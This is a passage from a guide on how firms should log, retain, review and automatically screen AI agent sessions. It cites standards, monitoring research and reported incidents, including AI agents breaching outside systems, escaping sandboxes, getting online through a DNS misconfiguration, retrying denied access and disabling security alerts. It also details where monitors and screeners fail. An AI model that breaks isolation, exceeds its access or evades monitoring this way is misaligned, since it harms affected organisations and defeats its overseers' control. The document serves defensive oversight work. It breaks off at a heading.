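AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. It assigns incident investigation to the operational logs. In the Medicare case, a company that kept operational logs for 30 days would have deleted those of the session on 19 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI documented the access. The victim's logs matter too. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports Albanese saying that an investigation would examine why government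 systems had missed the breach. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on day 88. If its portal had kept logs for 90 days, its staff would have had two days to save them.

The text of tool results also has to be kept after the first notice of an incident, because later accounts may differ. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. The company may have found new evidence or described the old evidence differently. In either case, only someone with the tool results could check which account was right.

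On this evidence, 90 days is too short for any agent that can reach outside systems. Six months would have covered all three cases with time left to investigate, but not a January incident that Anthropic disclosed only in September. A year is safer, and the extra storage costs the example firm little. The firm should also suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, for the session in question and for others that used the same agent, model version or credential.

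These delays are probably shorter than the true average because they come only from incidents that somebody found. A firm that deletes all text after 30 days will rarely discover an incident older than that, so its own figures will make it look as if it detects everything within a month.

### Legal minimums and limits

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for sorting job applications but not most coding agents. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use them, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed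 these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 12 specifies the purposes of the log, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A provider could keep minimal metadata for six months and reasonably claim to comply. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, may eventually supply more detail. It was still a draft in 2025, so a firm should check its status before writing it into a contract.

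PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle payment cards to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis. It also forbids them from keeping a card's security code after the payment is authorised, even in encrypted form. If a customer types that code into a chat with an agent, keeping the full transcript breaks the standard, so the company has to redact the code before it stores anything.

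The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what a stated purpose needs and allows organisations to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. It gives no number of days, so the firm has to choose a period and justify it. A table showing how long past incidents took to detect is a much stronger justification than the possibility of needing the data one day. Such a table better supports a long period for agents that can reach customers' data than for other agents.

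The US government has recently reduced its own logging requirements. It issued a 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, after an intrusion through the software company SolarWinds, when agencies couldn't reconstruct what the intruders had done. According to GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14*, the 2021 memorandum required agencies to keep logs in active storage for 12 months and then in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search, for another 18 months. Most agencies never reached the memorandum's highest tier.

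On 22 May 2026, the director of the Office of Management and Budget replaced the old logging rules for federal agencies with M-26-14. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, credits the old rules with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but concludes that keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use was "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Logs must now be immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, with time allowed to restore them from an archive. The rules cover civilian agencies and the companies that run systems for them, but not national security systems.

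The memorandum is inconsistent about how long agencies must keep logs searchable. One appendix requires six months from every agency. The appendix for grading agencies' progress requires six months only at the top level, "Optimal", and three months at the level below, "Advanced". Because "Advanced" is the highest level with a deadline, an agency could meet every deadline and still fall short of the six-month minimum. The "Optimal" level also requires just-in-time access, where a permission exists only while somebody needs it, and two approvals before anyone disposes of old logs. Both are good rules for a store of agent transcripts.

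Suppliers' default settings may not meet any of these periods. In 2025, OpenAI generally kept text that passed through its API for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and Amazon's CloudTrail showed 90 days of administrative events. Microsoft's standard audit service kept records for 180 days, while Amazon's CloudWatch kept logs indefinitely unless the customer set a limit. A firm that relied on OpenAI's 30-day copy would have had nothing left in any of the three cases above, even if OpenAI had been willing to share it. These defaults change, so a firm should write the period it needs into its contracts and export its own copy.

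### Choosing a level

A firm should decide how much detail to log based on what the agent's permissions allow, not on its assigned task. The Medicare model was looking up public statistics, and the Philadelphia model was trying out web pages. Both agents could send any data to someone else's server, even though their tasks sound harmless.

| What the agent can do | What to keep | Minimum period |
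|---|---|---|
| Read low-risk material, with no route to the outside | Metadata with targets, and the standing instructions | One year |
| Read personal or secret data, or text from outsiders, with no route to the outside | Also tool content | Six months for the text |
| Open web pages, submit forms, send messages, run commands, spend money or change shared systems | Transcript | Six months, or a year where other people's systems are in reach |
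| Change permissions or monitoring, start other machines, or work in an environment that another company built | Transcript and snapshot | One year |

The metadata stays for at least a year in every row. Opening web pages is grouped with sending messages because an agent can send data out by putting it in the address it requests. If an agent fits several rows, the lowest one applies.

A firm can also remove some of an agent's permissions instead of adding detail to its log. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the false tip. An agent that can't reach the web needs a smaller log, which holds less of other people's data.

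The clearest sign that a firm keeps too little is an investigation that ends with "unknown" when one more level of detail would have answered the question. Another is an outside complaint about a session the firm has already deleted. If reviewers keep asking to open sealed text only to find out which file an agent touched, the metadata is not detailed enough.

Too much detail is harder to notice than too little, because nobody complains about a transcript that no one needed. Signs may include engineers turning off logging because it slows their agents, or a sealed store that nobody has opened for a year except to test it. Extra text takes no reviewer time until someone opens it, but it increases what a thief could take. Every three months, the firm could pick a few sessions nearly due for deletion and ask someone who wasn't involved to work out what the agent did, for whom and with what result.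 If that person can consistently do this from the metadata alone, the firm can probably delete that agent's text sooner.

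## Organising human review: who reads what, and how often

A stored log helps a firm detect incidents only if somebody regularly reads part of it. The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2025) warns that attackers know many organisations keep audit logs for compliance but rarely analyse them, and that intruders sometimes control machines for months or years as a result. CIS gives no figures, and it isn't neutral, since it publishes security controls meant to solve this problem. But logs could easily go unread at the example firm too, because its agents run 2,000 sessions a day and reviewers can read only a small fraction of them. The firm therefore has to decide which sessions to review, how soon, and who reviews them.

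### Four kinds of review

An alert response starts when software reports something urgent, such as an agent opening a canary password file. A person looks at it within minutes. This is the fastest kind of review, but it finds only problems somebody anticipated when writing the alert.

A scheduled queue is a list of less urgent items that a reviewer works through at a set time. It can reveal patterns that no single alert would. Suppose an agent asks to open the payroll folder once in each of twelve sessions, and the gateway refuses every time. Any one refusal shows that the control worked, but twelve suggest that a standing instruction or a saved note keeps sending the agent there. Its next attempt may use a route that the gateway doesn't cover.

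For a random sample, software picks sessions by chance, whether or not they were flagged, so reviewers can find problems that nobody wrote a rule for. A reviewer who was given the session from the earlier upload example and checked the host's log could have found the password file in the archive. The random sample is also the only one of the four reviews that lets the firm estimate how much the others miss. It should be drawn from all sessions, including those that crashed, by software that the agents' owners don't control.

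A periodic check covers permissions and logging settings instead of sessions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in five countries, describes an invented firm that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. The firm assesses those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses and approves payments under the agent's identity. The audit logs look legitimate, so a reviewer might read every entry without noticing anything wrong. A monthly check of permissions could have found the excess access before anyone used it. However, this check can't show whether an agent misused access it was supposed to have.

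### Intervals in existing standards

AU-6, the control for audit review in NIST's catalogue, leaves each organisation to decide how often to review its records, what signs to look for and who receives the findings. The text in *Audit and Accountability*, from FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, also requires the organisation to adjust the level of review when credible information shows that the risk has changed. For the example firm, that information could include news that another company's agents, running on the same model, had broken into outside systems.

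The third-party reference *AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting*, from myctrl.tools, lists FedRAMP's required review interval as "at least weekly". FedRAMP's own text does not include this interval and places audit review under its rules for detecting vulnerabilities. A cloud supplier should ask FedRAMP which rule applies before relying on the weekly figure.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is much more specific. Companies must review the following at least once a day:

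- all security events
- logs from systems that store, process or transmit card data
- logs from all critical systems
- logs from systems that perform security functions, such as authentication servers

If an agent handles card payments, its tool gateway would probably belong in the last group, because it decides which requests to allow. Under the Council's guidance, daily means 365 days a year. Companies can choose the interval for other logs, but they have to justify it in a written risk analysis and review that analysis at least every 12 months. Since 31 March 2025, they have also had to use automated tools for these reviews, because the volume of data makes manual review difficult "even for one or two systems".

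CIS Safeguard 8.11 sets a minimum of one review a week, but CIS leaves it out of its most basic tier of controls. An assessor compares the times of two consecutive reviews and gives a score of zero if they are more than seven days apart, so a cursory weekly review would pass. The PCI standard has a better test because assessors must also observe whether the company addresses the anomalies it finds.

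### Review intervals and the speed of agents

If an incident can happen at any time, a daily review will find it after 12 hours on average and 24 hours at most, and a weekly review after three and a half days on average, assuming the reviewer recognises it. The sub-agent that copied the customer table finished within three minutes of reading the password, so even an hourly review would almost certainly have been too late to stop it.

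Regular reviews can still prevent a problem from recurring. Suppose a poisoned documentation page affects 1 percent of the example firm's sessions, or 20 a day. Up to 20 sessions could go wrong before a daily review, and up to 140 before a weekly one. An early review also gives the firm more time to save outside logs before their owners delete them.

Daily review is a sensible minimum for agents that can reach outside systems or sensitive data. Weekly review is enough for agents that read only low-risk material and cannot reach outside systems. Daily review should include weekends, because agents work through them. If a firm reviewed its logs only on weekdays, an incident at 18:00 on Friday would go unreviewed for 63 hours, until 09:00 on Monday.

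### Approval before the action

Later review can't stop a fast agent, so the firm needs a person to approve the most dangerous actions beforehand. In joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, six agencies recommend human approval before any action that has a high impact or where an error would do serious harm. Their examples are system resets, network egress (traffic leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

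The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. In another of their invented cases, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to write to the whole file system, so it does both.

The advice on network egress, taken literally, would be unworkable for many firms. If a tenth of the example firm's 100,000 daily tool calls send data outside the firm, people would have to approve 10,000 requests a day, or about seven a minute around the clock. They would soon approve requests without reading them. The firm should instead require approval only for new destinations and unusually large uploads.

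The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend combining human review with automated analysis, and regularly auditing changes to agents' identities and privileges. They want independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and to flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. They advise reviewers to prioritise cases where a guardrail was triggered or a person denied an action. The guidance sets no review interval.

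The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would make review much easier, but the example firm already uses its coding agent in a project that contains the password to a live customer database.

### Roles and independence

The example firm needs people in four roles. The on-call responder receives urgent alerts at any hour and must be able to suspend an agent, revoke its credentials and stop its logs from being deleted without asking the agent's owner. The reviewer works through the queue and the random sample, and decides whether each event was harmless, a near-miss or an incident. The investigator takes over confirmed incidents and can open the text of every session involved. The log administrator makes sure that records arrive and stay intact, but doesn't interpret them.

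The reviewer shouldn't be the person who launched the agent. If the engineer in the coding task reviewed the sub-agent's session, they would be judging their own instructions, and perhaps their own approvals. They might also be tempted to call the event harmless to get the agent back at work before a deadline. Even an honest engineer may overlook something, because they know what they meant the agent to do and are likely to assume that it did so.

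Tarleton State University's *AU-6* gives routine log review to each system's custodians, who report suspicious activity to either the system's owner or the university's chief information security officer, or to both. This is reasonable for detecting outside intruders, whom a custodian has no reason to protect, but it is a poor model for agents because a custodian could be reviewing the results of their own settings and reporting them only to the owner.

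The best argument for letting engineers review their own agents is that they know what normal work looks like. A reviewer from another team might waste an hour on a strange command that the engineer could explain in a minute. The firm can get most of this benefit with an outside reviewer who reads the log, writes down a provisional finding, and then asks the engineer for an explanation. The reviewer should check that explanation against the log, as they would with an agent's closing message.

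A small firm may not have a separate security team. Two engineering teams could review each other's agents, but each may go easy on the other. A manager should therefore reread some of their findings. The firm could also hire an outside reviewer. NIST's discussion of AU-6, reproduced by STIGViewer, allows another authorised organisation to do the review if the first one can't. The PCI Security Standards Council makes a company that uses outside reviewers responsible for explaining its systems and normal traffic to them.

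### A severity scale

The scale below is a starting point for the example firm. The response time runs from when software raises an alert or a reviewer notices the event.

| Level | What has happened | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Harm is continuing, or an agent is acting outside the firm's control | A sub-agent is copying the customer table | 15 minutes, at any hour |
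| 2. High | An agent broke a rule or caused harm, but has stopped | An archive containing the live password reached an outside service | 1 hour, at any hour |
| 3. Medium | A near-miss, or a control that failed without known harm | The gateway refused an attempt to open the payroll folder | Next daily review |
| 4. Low | Any other security event | An agent listed a folder outside its task that held nothing sensitive | Next weekly review |

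A first response means a named person has looked at the evidence and either contained the agent or recorded why that wasn't necessary. Moving the alert to another team's queue doesn't count.

A 15-minute response deadline is still too slow to stop the sub-agent that copied the customer table. If opening the password file had raised an alert at 09:14, a responder who took the full 15 minutes would have arrived 12 minutes after the session ended. For level 1 alerts, software should therefore suspend the agent immediately, and the responder should decide whether to restart it.

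The firm should set an event's level by the worst outcome consistent with the evidence. If nobody knows whether the uploaded archive contained the password, the event is level 2 until somebody finds out. If the firm graded events only by confirmed harm, the agents with the worst logs would look the safest, because any harm they caused would be the hardest to confirm.

### A review calendar

| When | What the firm reviews | Who |
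|---|---|---|
| At any hour | Level 1 and 2 alerts | On-call responder |
| Every day | Level 3 events, requests that a person denied, changes to logging, and unexplained differences between capture points | Reviewer |
| Every working day | A random sample of sessions since the last sample | Reviewer |
| Every week | Level 4 events, grouped by agent and cause, and overdue repairs | Reviewer and security manager |
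| Every month | Agents' permissions and credentials, and the list of running agents against the inventory | Reviewer, with the log administrator |
| Every month | A few closed reviews, read again from the start | A second reviewer |
| Every three months | A test of the logging with known actions | Someone other than the log administrator |
| Within a day of a new model, tool or permission | The agent's permissions and logging, and its first sessions | Reviewer |

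The last row matters because an agent can suddenly become more dangerous. If the firm connects its ticket-sorting agent to the email system on the second of the month, reviewers who rely on the monthly check could miss the change for four weeks. The right size for the random sample depends on how rare a problem the firm wants to find.

### A completed review record

An invented record shows what a reviewer should write down. It covers a version of the story in which the sub-agent read the database password but did nothing further.

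| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Review | r-77, daily queue, 8 December 2026, 10:05 to 10:31 |
| Reason for review | Session s-2 opened a file on the list of credential files |
| What the reviewer read | Metadata for s-1 and s-2; full text of s-2; database logins from 09:14 on 7 December to 10:20 on 8 December |
| What the reviewer did not read | Full text of s-1 |
| Finding | Level 3. The agent received the live password. No sign that anyone used it |
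| Reason | The permission "read repository" covered the file. The documentation page held no planted instruction. The database shows only the usual logins |
| Action | Database team to replace the password by 11:00 today. Gateway team to block credential files in rule 14 by 11 December |
| Reviewer | reviewer-06, who has no role in running this agent |
| Checked by | reviewer-02, 9 December. Reread s-2 and agreed. Checked database logins up to 10:55 on 8 December, when the old password stopped working |
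| Closed | 11 December, after the gateway refused a test request for the file |

The entry for what the reviewer did not read shows a later investigator how far the finding extends. If the main agent turns out to have caused a problem in s-1, the investigator knows that nobody has read its text yet. The second reviewer also found a gap in the first reviewer's search of the database logins, which stopped at 10:20 although the old password worked until 10:55. Somebody still had to check those 35 minutes.

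The review stayed open until a test showed that the repair worked. If the review had closed when the reviewer assigned the repair, the gateway team could have forgotten to do it without anyone noticing.

### Obstacles to regular review

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views for NIST from 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants. It lists several obstacles that directly affect human review. Organisations add users and locations faster than they can add people to watch the systems. Human review is expensive, and it is hard to hire or train people who understand AI well enough to do it. Logs are scattered across many machines, so reviewers may struggle to assemble one complete session.

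Other obstacles would remain even with a larger budget. Participants asked who should do the monitoring, how often, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" One noted that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. Another asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures. A company that monitors itself has the same conflict of interest as the engineer. This matters especially to a customer that rents an agent and depends on the vendor to review it.

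These opinions come from notes NIST staff took at the meetings, so they don't show how common each problem is. They also date from the spring of 2025, and many concern AI systems in general rather than agents. The gaps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring of their own agents in 2026 are firmer evidence, though from only two cases. Both companies have far more money and expertise than most firms that use agents.

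### Signs that review has stopped working

A review process can meet its schedule every day and still find nothing. One sign of this is that reviewers close items too quickly. At ten seconds for each tool call, a glance through a session of 50 calls takes more than eight minutes, so a reviewer who marks forty such sessions as read in half an hour hasn't read them. A better response than setting a minimum reading time is to have a second person reread some of the closed sessions, and to find out whether the queue is too long. A minimum won't solve the problem, because a reviewer can leave the window open and do something else.

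An alert without an owner can wait for days even if several people have seen it. In the log, such alerts are assigned to a team or a shared mailbox instead of a person, or have no time of first response. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal was similarly delayed in a mailbox for public tips. The example firm can test its arrangements by having someone open a canary file late on a Saturday night and measuring how long a named person takes to respond.

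If reviewers correctly report three months in a row that agents can read the same password file, the firm is paying for reviews without benefiting from them. The security manager should count findings that have the same cause as an earlier one, and each repair should have an owner and a deadline. If the firm decides to accept the risk instead, someone senior enough to answer for the decision should sign it, and the record should include a date to reconsider it.

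Reviewers may also stop reading anything that software hasn't flagged. The joint guidance could unintentionally encourage this, because it gives priority to cases where a guardrail was triggered. The random sample is the easiest task to postpone in a busy week, since nobody is waiting for its result. The sign that this is happening is that every session in a month's closed reviews has an alert attached. The firm should reserve time for the random sample, however many alerts there are, and reduce the number of low-level alerts if reviewers run out of hours.

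## Screening logs automatically before people read them

A screener is an automated rule, classifier or model that selects sessions for a person to read. It largely determines whether reviewers have time left for a random sample. Its recall is the share of bad sessions it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags.

The simplest way to screen logs is to have a language model read everything, but this is expensive. The example firm's agents produce 2.5 GB of new text a day, or roughly 625 million tokens (fragments of text that average about four characters in English). At an assumed $2 per million tokens, reading it all once would cost $1,250 a day, or about $456,000 a year, far more than storing it costs. The firm can avoid most of this expense by screening in stages, running cheap checks on every session and expensive ones only on the few that remain.

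### From a cheap rule to a person

A rule that checks every session's metadata flags the one in which the sub-agent copied the customer table, because the sub-agent read a file on the credential list and then ran a query that returned more than 10,000 rows. A model reads the transcript and finds that the main agent had asked only where a test gets its settings, so nobody had requested customer data. An investigating model, an agent with read-only access to other logs, then looks up the database's record of the query, the gateway rule that allowed the file read, and the stored copy of the documentation page. It writes a short case file that lists the evidence and what remains unknown. The on-call responder reads the case file and decides what to do.

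The table gives assumed figures for an ordinary day at the example firm. The 26 minutes per case is how long the invented review of the password file took.

| Stage | Sessions a day | Cost a day | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules check the metadata | 2,000 | A few cents | Anything that no rule describes or no field records |
| A model reads the transcript | 100 | About $63 | Sessions it misjudges, or whose evidence is in another session |
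| An investigating model gathers context | 15 | $75, at $5 a case | Cases it closes with a plausible but wrong explanation |
| A person decides | 5 | Just over two hours, at 26 minutes a case | Alerts that arrive at night, or that the person closes too quickly |

The two model stages together cost about $138 a day, roughly a ninth of the cost of reading everything. But losses multiply, because each stage receives only what the previous one passed on. If every stage catches 90 percent of the bad sessions that reach it, the four together catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. The rules should therefore flag generously, since later stages can discard false alarms but can't recover sessions they never received.

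The investigating model needs wide access to sealed text, and it reads whatever the agent read, including any planted instructions. It should have no tool that can change anything or send anything outside the firm, and the firm should log its tool calls like any other agent's.

A screener that checks one request at a time can also miss an attack spread across many requests, each of which may look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic's new monitoring for business customers searches for patterns across requests and writes up each suspected threat as a case. The case contains no prompts or responses, so a customer can send it to its SIEM platform without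 copying sensitive text there. At the example firm, the screener should check a sub-agent's session together with its parent session and count refusals by agent and by credential over several days.

Companies that run their own models can also have the model screen its own conversations as a first stage. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic prompts its model Claude, after each response, to assess the conversation so far. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look, and why. This takes little extra compute because the servers still hold the processed conversation in memory. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate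 of 1 percent.

Those percentages measure agreement with another model, so a harmful conversation that both models judged harmless doesn't count as a miss. The method is meant to catch people who misuse Claude. If the agent itself is the suspect, its assessment has the same weakness as an agent's own risk score, and a firm should use it only to flag additional sessions, never to skip one.

### Fixed rules that decide when a model audits

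*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measures how detection changes when rules decide which actions a model examines. The system checks each action against the rules before it runs. Some rules look only at the pending action, such as the type of command. Others also require an earlier event, such as sensitive data entering the agent's input before an upload. If a rule fires, the auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the task and the most recent records and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the session, blocks the pending action and terminates the agent.

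The researchers didn't write the detailed rules by hand. They began with one broad rule, which sent the auditor every action that could change something or send information out. A second copy of the model then rewrote the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed and wrongly flagged sessions. The system accepted a revision only if it raised this score:

J = TPR − FPR − λ × C/C₀

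TPR is the true-positive rate, also called recall, and FPR is the false-positive rate. C is the average number of tokens used to audit a session, C₀ is that average under the starting rule, and λ sets how much token use counts. With λ at 0.1, halving token use from its starting level counts as much as gaining five percentage points of recall.

The final test used 149 recorded sessions from OpenAgentSafety, a public collection of simulated workplace tasks. Of these, 81 were unsafe, and none of their tasks had appeared in the tuning data.

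| What the model audited | Unsafe sessions flagged | Safe sessions flagged | Audits per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69 percent fewer tokens than a full audit of every action and flagged 59 unsafe sessions, compared with the full audit's 66. It missed ten of those 66 but caught three others. In five of the ten missed sessions, no rule sent the decisive action to the auditor. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log identified only by element number, so the rules had no button text to check. A better log entry might have helped. In the other five sessions, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

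The full audit still missed 15 of the 81 unsafe sessions, so even a firm that had a current model check every action would need other ways to find incidents.

The 72.8 percent recall also counts 14 sessions as detections even though the tuned system flagged them only because the model provider's safety filter blocked the audit request. Without those 14, recall could be as low as 55.6 percent. Flagging a session that the filter blocks is the right policy, since nobody has established that the session is harmless. But the firm doesn't control the filter, and the screener's results could suddenly change if the provider changes it.

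The false-positive rate is even less certain. It was 5.9 percent in the final test but 24.2 percent on a separate validation set of sessions. At the example firm, those rates would produce about 118 and 484 false alarms a day. The test also left out sessions where the agent attempted an unsafe action without completing it, and sessions where the benchmark's two methods of judging safety disagreed. It therefore provides little evidence about near-misses and borderline cases, which take up much of a reviewer's time.

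Zhang, Yang and Xu also simulated two attacks on groups of agents, one to obtain a secret key and the other to destroy a data store. The tuned system flagged all ten attack sessions in each, raised no false alarms in ten harmless sessions, and used 82 and 86 percent fewer tokens than a full audit. These results are encouraging but based on few sessions. A screener that catches only three in four attacks would still catch all ten about one time in eighteen. The researchers suggest adding harmless sessions with legitimate sensitive operations to future tests. Such sessions would probably produce more audits and false alarms.

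### Finding the entry that matters

A screener is more useful if it also identifies the entry the reviewer should read. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 148 recorded agent sessions in which people with software debugging experience had marked 841 errors. Models had to name the step where each error occurred and the type of error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent on the two together. Some sessions were too long to fit in a model's input.

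That score is for models from spring 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) uses the same sessions to test a newer framework for diagnosing agents' failures. It notes that the coding sessions are much longer than the research sessions and contain more tool calls, which makes the right step harder to find.

Most of TRAIL's error types also have little to do with security. Examples include an agent printing more text than its instructions allowed and a service refusing a request because the agent had sent too many. A model can correctly flag a session for review without locating every such error, so a low score on TRAIL doesn't rule out useful screening.

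A reviewer probably shouldn't rely on the screening model's summary alone. The firm can require the model to give the identifier of each log entry it relies on and quote the relevant words. An ordinary program can then check that the entry exists and contains the quotation. This would expose invented evidence, but not evidence that the model overlooked.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is a much larger example, although most of the figures come from the company. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as it was in March. The model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session, including the reasoning trace and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It assigned a category and severity, and passed only suspicious sessions to people.

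Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions, which OpenAI said was more than 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real session raised an alert at the highest level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most about one session in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. At that rate, the example firm would receive a moderate alert about every ten days.

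Even a few alerts can reveal a problem that is simple to fix. One agent repeatedly tried to get around an "Access is denied" message before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its standing instructions had encouraged these attempts, and reworded them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

The coverage figure applied only to internal coding. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they compromised Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running in those evaluations. Coverage of coding may also have fallen later. METR and Redwood Research, which tested the system from outside, traced a likely gap in Codex monitoring between May and July to the monitor skipping the points where an agent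 summarises its earlier text. A firm should therefore measure coverage regularly and for each kind of work, including tests.

On 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described an expanded system with four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal numerical activity instead of its text. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that meant false alarms. It is still evaluating whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the next layer a random 5 percent of the traffic they don't flag. Only a company with access to a model's internal workings can use such probes, but the example firm could sample a random 5 percent of the sessions its rules don't flag.

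NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that some traffic skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1. This includes internal Codex traffic and the most advanced models' reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The random 5 percent therefore applies only to the remaining traffic.

Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For traffic that skips the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, which covers the points the previous version missed. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

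Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the whole history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one version to find incidents that may need intervention and another to find behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. Layer 3 is the step most worth copying because it automatically compares records from different capture points while the evidence is recent.

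The choice of model also affects recall. According to Diario TI, monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those using two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. A firm that switches to a cheaper screening model should rewrite the instructions and repeat its tests.

Changes to the agent's model can have a similar effect. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour, and that advanced models such as Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning traces reveal. A screener that relies mainly on those traces could therefore get worse when the firm upgrades its agents, even if the screener stays the same. The firm can check for this by running the screener on known bad sessions with the reasoning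 traces removed. If the screener then misses most of them, it needs better rules for tool calls.

### The human stage at OpenAI

OpenAI's highest-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, but false alarms prevent the company from paging people around the clock for all its traffic. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other pages go out only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. Even a low false-positive rate can therefore delay review of a serious alert until morning. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The example firm's rule for level 1 alerts, which suspends the agent immediately, is safer but makes each false alarm more disruptive.

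An alert can also go unanswered during the day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach.

An agent may interfere with alerts by accident. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent thought this instruction covered monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. The screener should therefore send its alerts through a service that agents have no permission to change.

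### A replay and a live alert

OpenAI has reported two tests of the expanded system. In the first, it replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

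The replay is evidence that the recorded activity contained enough signs of trouble for the new monitors to recognise. It can't measure how well they would detect a different incident. OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident and uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors, so it would have been surprising if they had missed this one. The recorded agents also couldn't react to intervention, while live ones might have tried another route. The 30 hours help only if somebody reads the alert and acts on it, which the replay didn't test. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

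OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* had already claimed in August that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is correct, the main failures in July were in coverage and response, because OpenAI had software that could recognise the behaviour but wasn't using it on those evaluations. A firm in that position would benefit more from extending its existing screener to every place where agents run than from building a better one.

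The second test was a real incident in September. During training, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to get online from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

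This is better evidence than the replay because it involved a live agent and a human response. But it is one success, reported by the company, and doesn't show how many incidents the monitors missed. OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates.

### Estimating what the screener missed

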